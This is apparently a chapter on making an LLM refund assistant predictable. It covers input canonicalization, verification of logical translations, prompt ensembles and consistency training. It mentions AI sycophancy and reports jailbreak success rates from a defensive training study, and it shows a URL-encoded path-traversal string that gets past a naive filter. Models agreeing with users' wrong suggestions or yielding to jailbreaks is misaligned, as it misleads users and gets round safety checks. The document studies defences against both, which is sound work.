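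## Can free text be rewritten into a standard form safely?

A template fixes the shop's part of the prompt, and a schema or grammar limits the model's reply, but the customer's message is still free text. Canonicalization would narrow the message too, by having a program rewrite it into one standard form. The model that decides on refunds would read only that form.

### One form for each meaning

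The designer starts with an equivalence relation, which specifies which inputs count as the same. For the refund assistant, x ≡ y could mean that messages x and y ask the shop for the same thing. A canonicalization map c then assigns a form to every input so that

1. c(x) ≡ x (the form keeps the meaning), and
2. if x ≡ y, then c(x) = c(y) (equivalent inputs get the same form).

The requests "Can I get a refund on order 58213? The kettle was cracked" and "kettle 58213 came broken, money back pls" would both become "Refund order 58213, reason: damaged". Rewriting a standard form again leaves it unchanged, because the standard form c(x) is equivalent to the original request x.

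Any model g placed behind such a map is invariant. Let f(x) = g(c(x)) be the whole system, and suppose x ≡ y:

c(x) = c(y), by property 2.
So f(x) = g(c(x)) = g(c(y)) = f(y).

The proof assumes nothing about g, so it holds even for a model that is very sensitive to wording. (If g's replies vary between runs, each possible reply has the same probability for both messages.) The proof doesn't show that the reply is right. If the model gives a wrong reply to a standard form, it gives a wrong reply to every wording of that request, but a designer can test all those wordings by testing the form.

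Real maps make two kinds of error. A false merge gives the same form to inputs with different meanings, which breaks property 1 for at least one of them. A missed merge gives different forms to equivalent inputs, which breaks property 2. The model may still handle both inputs correctly after a missed merge, but no model can after a false merge, because it receives identical text for two requests that need different answers. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy, since a map can prevent missed merges by turning every message into "Refund request" or prevent false merges by changing nothing.

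Whether a merge is false depends on the task. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of 2 and 6, which can share a form if the task is to tell odd from even, but not if it is to find the remainder after dividing by 3. Similarly, "kettle" and "toaster" can share a form when a customer asks how long refunds take, but not when the shop is about to issue a refund.

### Maps that ordinary code can compute

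Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can encode "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but a program that compares them finds a difference. A standard normalization called NFC converts both to the single character. Removing extra spaces is just as simple.

Even these maps can merge inputs that have different meanings. A stronger normalization, NFKC, also replaces a superscript 2 with an ordinary one, so "5²" becomes "52". Removing extra spaces is usually harmless in a customer's message, but it can change or break a Python program, where indentation is part of the meaning.

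Tokenization has an exact canonical form. A model's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split a text, such as "the" as one token or as "t" and "he". The tokenizer always picks the same one. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, write τ for the function that encodes text as tokens and κ for the one that decodes tokens back into text. For a token sequence δ, the canonical form is

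φ(δ) = τ(κ(δ))

which means decoding the tokens and encoding the text again. Two token sequences are equivalent when they decode to the same text, so a program can decide equivalence exactly, and φ makes neither kind of error. A sequence is already canonical if φ(δ) = δ. The canonical split isn't always the shortest or most natural one. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "Th" and "inging" into "T", "hing" and "ing".

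Models normally receive only canonical splits, because the serving program runs the tokenizer on every prompt. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks using other splits of the same text. The table shows how much of its usual performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random split | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
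| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen's result is impressive for a kind of input it never saw in training, but the other two models lost more. On ARC-Challenge, random splits cut OLMo's accuracy from 77.0% to 39.6%. Models without instruction tuning wrote near-gibberish when they received one character per token. A designer who relied on models to tolerate odd splits would have to test each one, whereas running the tokenizer removes the variation for all of them.

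The invariance proof holds for any choice of canonical form, but some choices can make the model less accurate on a given task. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

### Typing errors and false merges

Typing errors are harder to canonicalize because "could be a typo of the same word" is not an equivalence relation. "Aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt", so a map that gives every typo the same standard form as the intended word must merge "at" with "aunt". It must also merge both with any word that shares a typo with either. Jones and colleagues show that such chains can join words with no typo in common, such as "at" and "about".

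They allowed one typo per word, as long as the word's first and last letters stayed the same. Under this rule, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. Their map sorts the 100,000 most common words into clusters and replaces each word with the most frequent member of its cluster. It treats an unknown string as a typo of the most frequent word it could have come from.

One version of the map merges all words linked by shared typos. The other balances stability (typos rarely change the form) against fidelity (different words keep different forms), so it keeps some linked words separate. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the mapped text for six classification tasks.

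| System | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy against typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| BERT, all linked words merged | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT, balanced clusters | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The top two figures for typos are upper limits, because the search for harmful typos covered only a small part of the possible variants. The bottom two are exact, and an answer counts as right in them only if it is right under every variant, as in the strict accuracy that Faghih and colleagues measured on samples of paraphrases. An exact count was feasible because rewriting turns most variants into a few forms. With balanced clusters, all the variants had the same form for 66% of movie reviews, so BERT had to run only once on each of those reviews.

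This robustness lowered accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points. In the refund assistant, a map that merged all linked words would merge "never" and "newer", which differ by one inner letter, even though "never arrived" is one of the shop's refund reasons. Current models handle typos much better than BERT did. Zhou and colleagues found losses under 5%, so the shop has little reason to accept so many false merges.

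### Canonical sentences

Paraphrases can change every word in a message, so no table of similar words can bring them together. Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, used a language model for the rewriting and limited what it could write. In their method, a developer first writes a grammar that pairs each supported database query with a plain English sentence. The program then works in two steps:

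1. A language model reads the user's question, along with worked examples, and rewrites it as one of the grammar's sentences. Constrained decoding blocks everything else.
2. Ordinary code converts the sentence into the query.

One user asks "which january 2nd meetings is alice attenting" (typo in the original). The canonical form of this question is "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice".

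The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on questions about eight subjects, with 200 training examples for each, and checked whether the query returned the right answer. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 86% across the subjects. On a smaller sample with constrained output, the model averaged 77% when it wrote canonical sentences and 66% when it wrote queries directly. Without constraints, the averages were 63% for sentences and 51% for queries. The constrained runs also searched through more candidate outputs, which may explain part of their advantage.

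GPT-3 is an old model, and a current one would probably score higher. But the test was easier than handling a shop's inbox in one respect, because crowd workers had written the questions by rewording the canonical sentences, so every question had a matching sentence in the grammar. Real customers also ask for things the developer didn't think of, which may have no matching sentence.

For questions about a calendar, the correct interpretation was among the model's top five candidates 98% of the time. A shop could therefore show the customer a few candidate requests to choose from. In later work, such as *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021), the canonical sentence is optional, and the model can write the query directly. But a customer can't check a database query, so the sentence is still useful for confirmation.

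With this design, the invariance proof applies only from the canonical sentence onwards. A language model still selects that sentence, and may select different ones for messages that mean the same thing.

### The regress argument

A sceptic can object that the rewriting step just moves the original problem. Call the rewriting model r and the message m. The designer wants a condition P that makes this triple true:

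{P} r {r(m) ≡ m}

The rewriter r reads the same free text as the original model, so its precondition P is no easier to find than one for the original model. A second model that checked the rewrite against the message would need its own precondition, and so would a third model that checked the second.

Researchers who translate ordinary language into logic (autoformalization) face the same problem. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, accept that every method must trust some judgment that a formula captures what a sentence means. A survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), reports that syntax checks are the most widely adopted form of verification and that checking meaning is an open challenge. *VeriTrans* (2026) leaves correctness of meaning out of its scope. It aims to produce translations that people can reproduce and audit, and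 to err on the side of caution when it fails.

Rewriting a message as a standard request makes it much easier to examine, although the sceptic is right that it doesn't give the model a crisp precondition. A program can check the request's form, look up its order number, and compare several independent rewrites of the same message. The shop can also show the request to the customer, who knows what they meant and can settle whether the rewrite is right without a further check.

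If the shop shows the request to the customer, ordinary code should write the displayed sentence from the request, using a fixed template. If another language model wrote that sentence, the customer might approve one that doesn't match the request.

### "Refund me unless the replacement ships today"

Suppose the shop has promised to replace the cracked kettle, and the customer writes "refund me unless the replacement ships today". The model rewrites this as "Refund order 58213, $34.00, reason: damaged". Every check passes, because the order exists and belongs to the customer, the amount is right, and "damaged" is an allowed reason. But the rewrite has dropped the condition about the replacement. The shop would get the same form from a customer who wrote only "refund me", so this is a false merge.

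| Does the replacement ship today? | What the customer wants | What the rewritten request does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The new kettle and no refund | Refunds $34 |
| No | A refund | Refunds $34 |

The rewrite leads to the right outcome when the replacement is late, so tests with only late replacements would miss the error. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the result of a silent mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate" because the proof is valid but answers a different question. Later steps can't correct the error if they receive only the rewritten request. Similarly, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that if the formal version of a written policy omits a condition, enforcing that version cannot restore the condition.

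The schema is part of the problem because it has no field for a condition. Even a model that interpreted the message correctly would have to drop the "unless" or refuse to write a request. The designer could add a required field with three values: "none", "only if the replacement hasn't shipped by a given date", and "other". A program could then check the date condition against the warehouse's records and send anything marked "other" to staff. The model might still choose "none" by mistake, but the schema would no longer prevent it from giving the right answer.

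"Unless" also has two readings. Let S mean that the replacement ships today and R that the shop pays the refund. Logic textbooks usually read "R unless S" as

¬S → R

which requires a refund if the replacement doesn't ship and leaves the other case open. In conversation, people usually mean

¬S ↔ R

which also rules out a refund if it does ship. The two formulas disagree only when S and R are both true, so that the customer gets a kettle and the money. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be true together, can find this case automatically. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement between formalizations as a sign that the original text is ambiguous, and uses such cases to guide clarification. Here, the shop could ask, "If the replacement ships today, do you still want the refund?"

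Another check translates the formula back into ordinary language, formalizes the result again, and uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose this check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) and treat agreement as evidence of a faithful translation. The check wouldn't catch the dropped "unless", because once the first step has produced a plain refund request, accurate translation back and forth returns the same request. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that a successful round trip doesn't always mean the first translation was right.

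### Three translations instead of one

A program can have several models translate the same message independently and proceed only if they agree. A team at Amazon Web Services built this into a commercial tool called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues gives detailed error rates.

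The tool checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy:

1. Language models translate the policy into logical rules, which people can review and correct.
2. Three language models each translate the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. An SMT solver tests whether the three translations agree in meaning. By default, the tool reports the answer as ambiguous unless all three do.
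4. If they agree, the solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises. The tool approves the answer only if it does.

An and colleagues tested it on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, running each one three times. They used automatic translations of the policies without human review.

| | One translation | Three translations that must agree |
|---|---|---|
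| Wrong answers approved | 27 of 558 (4.8%) | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Right answers approved | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.4% |

The researchers define soundness as 1 minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions. A tool that approved nothing would score 100%, so they also report how many right answers the tool approves. For a payment, the share of approvals that were wrong matters more, and it was about one in 18. That share would be lower in a shop where fewer of the proposed answers were wrong. Amazon tested its own product on data it hasn't published. The researchers also made the wrong answers by altering right ones, so real errors may look different.

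Requiring all three translators to agree cut wrong approvals by much less than it would have if their errors were independent. If each translator led to a wrong approval 4.8% of the time, independent errors would make all three do so about 0.01% of the time (0.048³). The measured rate was 1.8%. The translators may tend to make the same mistakes. They also use the same translation of the policy, so an error in it affects all three.

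The solver has to compare the translations themselves, because translations with different meanings can get the same final verdict. In an example from *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), reversing an inequality changes the meaning of a formula, but the solver finds both versions satisfiable. A refund rule with "more than 30 days" instead of "less than 30 days" could pass a test of verdicts in the same way.

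An and colleagues also tried the tool on an airline's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation made the first rule absolute, which contradicted the rule for denied boarding, so the tool flagged the conflict when someone asked about that case. The tool would have found no conflict if the translation had also lost the rule for denied boarding.

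People spent several hours correcting the policy's translation. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the tool approved 20 of the 44 right answers instead of 11. The people making the corrections had already seen about two thirds of the cases, so the result may somewhat overstate the improvement.

Three translations of the "unless" message help if at least one keeps the condition, because the solver then finds a disagreement. If the schema has no field for conditions, all three will drop it and the solver will find no disagreement. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is too slow for some chats, so a shop could reserve the method for large refunds.

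### Asking about the difference between two rules

Acar and Goldweber reduce how much judgment must be trusted instead of repeating the judgment. They have language models propose several formulas for a statement, and a solver orders them from strictest to loosest. A language model then answers a narrow question about each step from a stricter formula to a looser one.

For the "unless" message, the candidates might be these rules for when the shop may pay:

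- A: pay if the replacement hasn't shipped by midnight and staff approve.
- B: pay if the replacement hasn't shipped by midnight.
- C: pay.

The search starts with A, once the model has accepted that A fits the message. Each move to a looser rule adds the cases that the looser rule allows and the stricter one forbids (looser ∧ ¬stricter), and the model is asked whether the message allows them. Moving from A to B adds payments without staff approval when nothing has shipped, which the message allows. Moving from B to C adds, among other cases, payments when the replacement has shipped. The question at this step therefore tests the condition that the rewrite dropped, and a model that answers correctly will stop at B.

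If the model wrongly rejects the step from A to B, the shop keeps a rule that is too strict, and the customer waits for staff. Only a wrongly accepted step can lead to a payment that the customer didn't ask for. So poor candidates don't make the result unsafe, provided the model never accepts a step it should reject.

In 20 expert-judged cases about cloud security, this method never chose an unsafe formula. Choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of the cases. Asking the same model about each whole formula, instead of the differences, also led to an unsafe choice in 25%, and to the rejection of every candidate in another 30%. With only 20 cases, the method's true failure rate could still be up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers found three unsafe choices in a further 152 cases, but they checked by hand only the cases that a language model had flagged, so there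 may be more.

### Canonicalize first, then check

Computer security has a long-standing rule that programs should canonicalize input before they validate it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that reverse this order. Suppose a file server rejects any path that contains "../", which would let a visitor reach files outside the public folder. An attacker instead writes "%2e%2e%2f", the same text in the encoding used for web addresses. The path passes the check, and then the server decodes it and opens the forbidden folder.

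The remedy is to decode and canonicalize the input, then validate the result. GCVE's copy of the *CWE-180* entry adds that a program should never decode the same input twice. Decoding "%252e" once gives "%2e", and decoding it again gives a full stop. Decoding is therefore unsafe to repeat, unlike a true canonicalization map, whose second run changes nothing. Rewriting by a language model is also unsafe to repeat because it might produce a different request the second time.

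The refund assistant should therefore rewrite the message once, store the resulting request, run every check on it, show it to the customer and use it to make the payment. A second model should not write the payment call from the whole chat, because that call would not have been checked.

The shop should keep the original message for disputes, and a check can safely read it too if the check can only stop a payment, never change the request. For example, ordinary code could look for "unless", "if" and "until" in the message, and send the chat to staff if it finds one when the request's condition field contains "none". It would miss "as long as the new one hasn't gone out", and it would stop some harmless messages, such as "let me know if you need a photo". The false alarms would take some staff time, but a missed condition would leave the shop no worse off than having no check.

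## Does combining several prompts make behaviour predictable?

Canonicalization tries to reduce every wording of a request to one standard form. With a prompt ensemble, a program instead gives the model the same task in several wordings and combines the answers, so that no single wording decides the result. The shop could write five versions of its refund template, or have another model paraphrase the customer's message five times. Combining the answers can make the assistant's behaviour steadier, but it doesn't give the designer a condition to check the message against before calling the model.

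### Averaging, voting and multiplying

Let pᵢ(c) be the probability that the model gives to answer c under prompt i. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, average these probabilities over n templates and pick the answer with the highest average:

average(c) = [p₁(c) + … + pₙ(c)] / n

A majority vote needs only the answers themselves. Each prompt's answer counts as one vote, and the most common answer wins.

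The rule that de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) use in *Waste Not, Want Not* multiplies the probabilities instead:

product(c) = [p₁(c) × … × pₙ(c)]^(1/n) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To write a longer reply, the program applies this rule to tokens instead of whole answers. At each step, it runs the model on every paraphrase, combines the next-token distributions and samples one token from the result.

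The rules can disagree. Suppose three prompts ask the model to choose what to do about a cracked kettle:

| | Refund | Review by staff | Return first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Votes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Voting and averaging select the refund. Multiplying the probabilities favours a review, which no prompt ranked first, because one very low probability is enough to make an answer lose. De Mijolla and colleagues chose multiplication because plain averaging tended to produce worse text, sometimes by picking tokens that were likely under only some of the paraphrases. Voronov and colleagues also tried voting, but it did poorly on tasks with many possible labels.

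If the model writes tool calls, the program should count votes for whole calls, not for each field. Suppose one prompt produces (kettle, late, no return), another (kettle, damaged, return first) and another (toaster, damaged, no return). Voting on each field separately gives (kettle, damaged, no return), which none of the prompts produced.

### What five votes are worth

Suppose the only choice is whether to pay, and each of five prompts gets 10% of messages wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three prompts are wrong about the same message is

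10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.86%

If all five prompts are wrong on the same messages, the majority vote is still wrong 10% of the time, and the shop has paid for four extra calls that didn't improve accuracy.

Voting can even increase the number of errors. Over 100 messages, the five prompts make 50 errors in total, and three errors on the same message are enough to make the majority wrong. If the errors fell three to a message, the majority would be wrong on 16 messages, more than any single prompt. In general, a majority vote errs at most twice as often as its average member, according to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a 2025 textbook.

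Real cases usually fall between independence and complete overlap. Let p be each prompt's error rate and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two prompts. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For m independent votes it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth:

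m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

m stays below 1/ρ however many prompts the designer adds. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand votes with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, five prompts are worth 1.7 independent votes.

The formula compares how much the vote varies, so it doesn't determine the error rate. One way to get a correlation of 0.5 is for the five prompts to be all right or all wrong together on a random half of the messages and to err independently on the rest. In that case, the majority is wrong 5.4% of the time.

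### Why prompts to one model fail together

All five prompts go to the same model, so if it learned something false in training, rewording the question may not help. The prompts also contain the same customer message, so if "the other one" is ambiguous in that message, it is ambiguous in all five.

Most of the measurements come from panels of models that judge other outputs. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judge configurations. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula above, the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, but adding a new prompt helped much less than adding a new model family.

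Other panels give similar figures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the prompt style, the model family or the training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors.

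Even a vote among different models can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

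Voting over repeated attempts can remove only errors that vary between attempts, and better models may not solve this problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that these errors become much rarer as models get larger, but errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question stay about as frequent or increase.

### Steadier averages, modest gains

The strongest evidence for ensembles comes from older models that were very sensitive to prompt layout. Voronov and colleagues compared single templates with ensembles that averaged the probabilities from five templates. On a two-label task, Llama 2 70B's mean accuracy rose from 83% with a single template to 95% with an ensemble, and the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1. Llama 2 13B improved less, from 79% to 85%, and its standard deviation fell from 17 points to 9. Accuracy usually rose little after four or five templates,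 and smaller ensembles could do worse than a single template if they included a bad one.

Liu's *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found a similar effect with 20 equivalent prompts for sorting questions by type. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across them. Voting over ten prompts cut the standard deviation of the agreement between labellings by 90% and raised average accuracy by about 9%, but required ten times as many model calls.

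These results matter most to anyone choosing a template without labelled test data. A team that has such data can pick one good template and freeze it, which removes the variation in its own wording and needs only one call per input.

Researchers have also varied prompts to raise accuracy, reasoning that different instructions lead a model to make different mistakes. Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Dipper*, ran a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model seven times on each problem and took a vote. Seven different reasoning prompts scored 57.31%, against 55.76% for seven runs without prompt variation. When all seven runs used just one of those reasoning prompts, the score averaged 56.55%. About half of the gain therefore seems to come from the prompts themselves, and mixing them added 0.76 points, or roughly four questions on a test of 480.

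In the full Dipper method, GPT-4o writes 200 candidate instructions, and a program selects a set that scores well on 20 sample questions and covers a wide range of meanings. With nine prompts, Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.5%, compared with 51.7% for nine runs without prompt variation. Qwen3-0.6B scored 49.3%, compared with 45.4%.

The gain disappeared in a test on a much larger model. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gave 50 olympiad problems to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with eight attempts at each. Using one prompt for all eight attempts solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a range of 34 to 42. Three mixtures of four prompts solved 40, 40 and 38. Nitarach concludes that diverse prompts don't work, because random sampling already varies the attempts and the alternative prompts are weaker. The differences are too small to rule out a slight benefit or a slight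 harm. On some of the unsolved problems, the model found the right answer but lost it in the vote because a wrong answer was more common.

### Averaging over the customer's wording

Varying the template doesn't deal with differences in how customers write. For that, the program has to paraphrase the message. In theory, this could make the system exactly invariant. Let E(x) be the set of all messages equivalent to x, and let the system average its answers over that set:

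F(x) = the average of p(c | y) over all y in E(x)

If x and x′ are equivalent, E(x) and E(x′) are the same set, so F(x) = F(x′). But nobody can list every way to ask for a refund, so in practice a program averages over a few paraphrases that a language model writes from the customer's words. Two customers who want the same thing will usually get different paraphrases, so their results can still differ. A paraphrase can also lose part of the meaning.

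De Mijolla and colleagues measured how much a small set of paraphrases helps. They asked four models 300 questions, each in an original and a reworded version, and scored how similar the two replies were in meaning, on a scale up to 100. Multiplying the distributions across several paraphrases raised the score from 85.6 to 86.9 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and from 72.0 to 72.3 for Mistral 7B. The Mistral gain is within the margin of error.

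Adding a second technique, which reuses the same random numbers for both replies, raised the scores to 89.7 and 82.7. Much of the original difference therefore came from random sampling, which a designer can also avoid by setting the temperature to 0. De Mijolla and colleagues warn that their sampling method doesn't guarantee consistency. Similarity is also a weak test for payments, since two replies can be nearly identical but refer to different orders.

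### Disagreement as a reason to stop

A designer can have the program check whether the prompts agree rather than follow the majority. If they produce different calls, the program pays nothing and either asks the customer which order they meant or passes the chat to staff.

How well the alarm works depends on whether the prompts' errors overlap. In the next table, each of the five prompts from before is wrong 10% of the time, and a decision goes ahead only if all five agree.

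| Errors | Messages that go to staff | Wrong decisions among those that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | about 1 in 59,000 |
| Shared on half the messages, independent on the rest | 20% | 6.3% |
| Always shared | 0% | 10% |

In the middle row, the shop sends a fifth of its messages to staff and only lowers the error rate on the rest from 10% to 6.3%. When the errors always coincide, the alarm never goes off, which could make the system look more reliable than it is.

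The shop could accept four votes out of five if staff time were expensive, or require all five if wrong refunds were expensive. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then chooses the threshold with the lowest expected loss, given the losses assigned to a false acceptance and a false rejection. The shop would need its own labelled examples to do the same.

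Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a version of this idea on a robot model. The model followed the original instruction, and they used 20 rephrasings only to estimate its chance of success. In most of their simulated settings, averaging the model's confidence over the rephrasings brought it closer to the actual success rate, reducing calibration error by up to about 40%. A robot could hand the task to a person when the estimate is low. Similarly, a shop could let one tested prompt write the refund call and use the others only to stop it.

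Using five prompts takes five calls, whether the system takes a majority vote or raises an alarm when the answers disagree. Sending the calls at the same time limits the delay to that of the slowest one, but a group of five is more likely to include a slow call than a single call is to be slow. If 5% of calls take longer than three seconds, independently of each other, 23% of groups of five will include at least one that does. A majority vote can stop once three answers agree, and an alarm can stop at the first disagreement, but a unanimous decision has to wait for all five. A shop could use the extra prompts only for large refunds, as with redundant translation into logic.

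Agreement doesn't show that the shared answer is right. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, note that a model can be perfectly consistent and still systematically wrong if all its answers share a prompt bias or lack the same piece of evidence. They tested consistency over repeated runs of one prompt as a way to spot wrong diagnoses in published case reports. Consistency was lower for a wrong diagnosis than for a right one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own probability for its answer did better, at 76%. The models were small and the temperature was low, so the repeated runs may have differed little, and varied prompts might do better.

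Code can check whether all five calls match, and the payment function could require that they do. But the program can run this check only after calling the model, so it isn't a precondition on the customer's message, and it doesn't ensure a correct refund. If a customer has bought two kettles and writes that "the kettle" arrived cracked, all five calls may return the more recent order, even though the customer didn't say which kettle was cracked.

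## Should models be trained to ignore wording, or should the interface remove it?

Templates, schemas, rewriting and voting all leave the model unchanged. A developer who can change the model's weights could instead train it to give the same answer to every wording of a request. The shop could then accept free text and call the model only once per message.

### Three ways to train on several wordings

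Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model a prompt x with the right answer y and adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss:

CE(x) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The simplest way to train for different wordings is to put each example m into k templates, all with the same right answer, and average the losses:

L = [CE(T₁(m)) + … + CE(Tₖ(m))] / k

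For the refund assistant, the message about the cracked kettle might appear in five templates, each paired with the call that refunds the kettle. This loss doesn't compare the model's outputs across the five wordings. The outputs become consistent only because training moves each one towards the same correct call.

Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), a method from 2024, adds a penalty for disagreement. For two wordings x and x′ of the same example, the loss is

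L = λ₁ CE(x) + λ₂ CE(x′) + λ₃ JS(p, q)

where p and q are the model's output probabilities under the two wordings, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and the λs set the weight of each term. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 0.69 when they don't overlap. If the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other, with the rest on "review", the divergence is about 0.10. It would also be 0 if the model gave the same wrong probabilities under both wordings, so the method still needs the right answers.

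Contrastive Instruction Tuning (CoIN), also from 2024, works on the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites evidence that models tend to group prompts by shared words instead of shared meaning. CoIN tries to reverse this by adding a second loss to the cross-entropy:

L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the internal states for two wordings of one example. Each s⁻ is the similarity to a different example, and the sum covers all of them. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. For the shop, s⁺ would compare the kettle message in templates A and B, and one s⁻ would compare the kettle and toaster messages, both in template A. The kettle and toaster messages share more words, but the loss falls only as the two kettle messages become the more similar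 pair.

### Training on a majority vote

All three methods need examples with known answers. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use the model's own majority vote instead:

1. The model answers each example under every template. If more than half of the templates give the same answer, that becomes the label. Otherwise training skips the example.
2. A cross-entropy loss trains the model to give this label under every template.
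3. A divergence loss pulls the dissenting and less confident templates towards the average of the most confident majority voters.

The researchers tested the method on 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the average chance that two templates gave the same answer to an example rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, and the average F1 score rose by 8.9 points. The second step alone did about as well, raising agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. On four datasets, the researchers held some templates out of training, and the gains extended to those too.

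This is like a prompt ensemble that makes its extra calls during training, but the model also learns the errors that the wordings share. Suppose the model handles a message correctly under 6 of 15 templates and makes the same mistake under the other 9. The majority label is then wrong, and training pushes the model's answers under the six correct templates towards it. On a dataset about word senses, where the majority labels were least reliable, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0. A shop that takes votes at run time can stop if the results are bad, but to undo the training it has to go back to the old weights.

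### Training on clean and altered prompts

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study, start from a different kind of variation. They take a clean prompt and add something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The model's own response to the clean prompt provides the training target, so nobody has to write one. They compare two versions:

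- Output training (Bias-augmented Consistency Training, or BCT) has the model answer the clean prompt, then trains it to produce the same tokens after the altered prompt. The loss is −log p(y_clean | x_altered).
- Activation training (Activation Consistency Training, or ACT) minimizes the squared distance between the internal states on the altered prompt and those the original model had on the clean one. It compares only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

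The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode off. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful request past the model's refusals.

| | Before | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
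| Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

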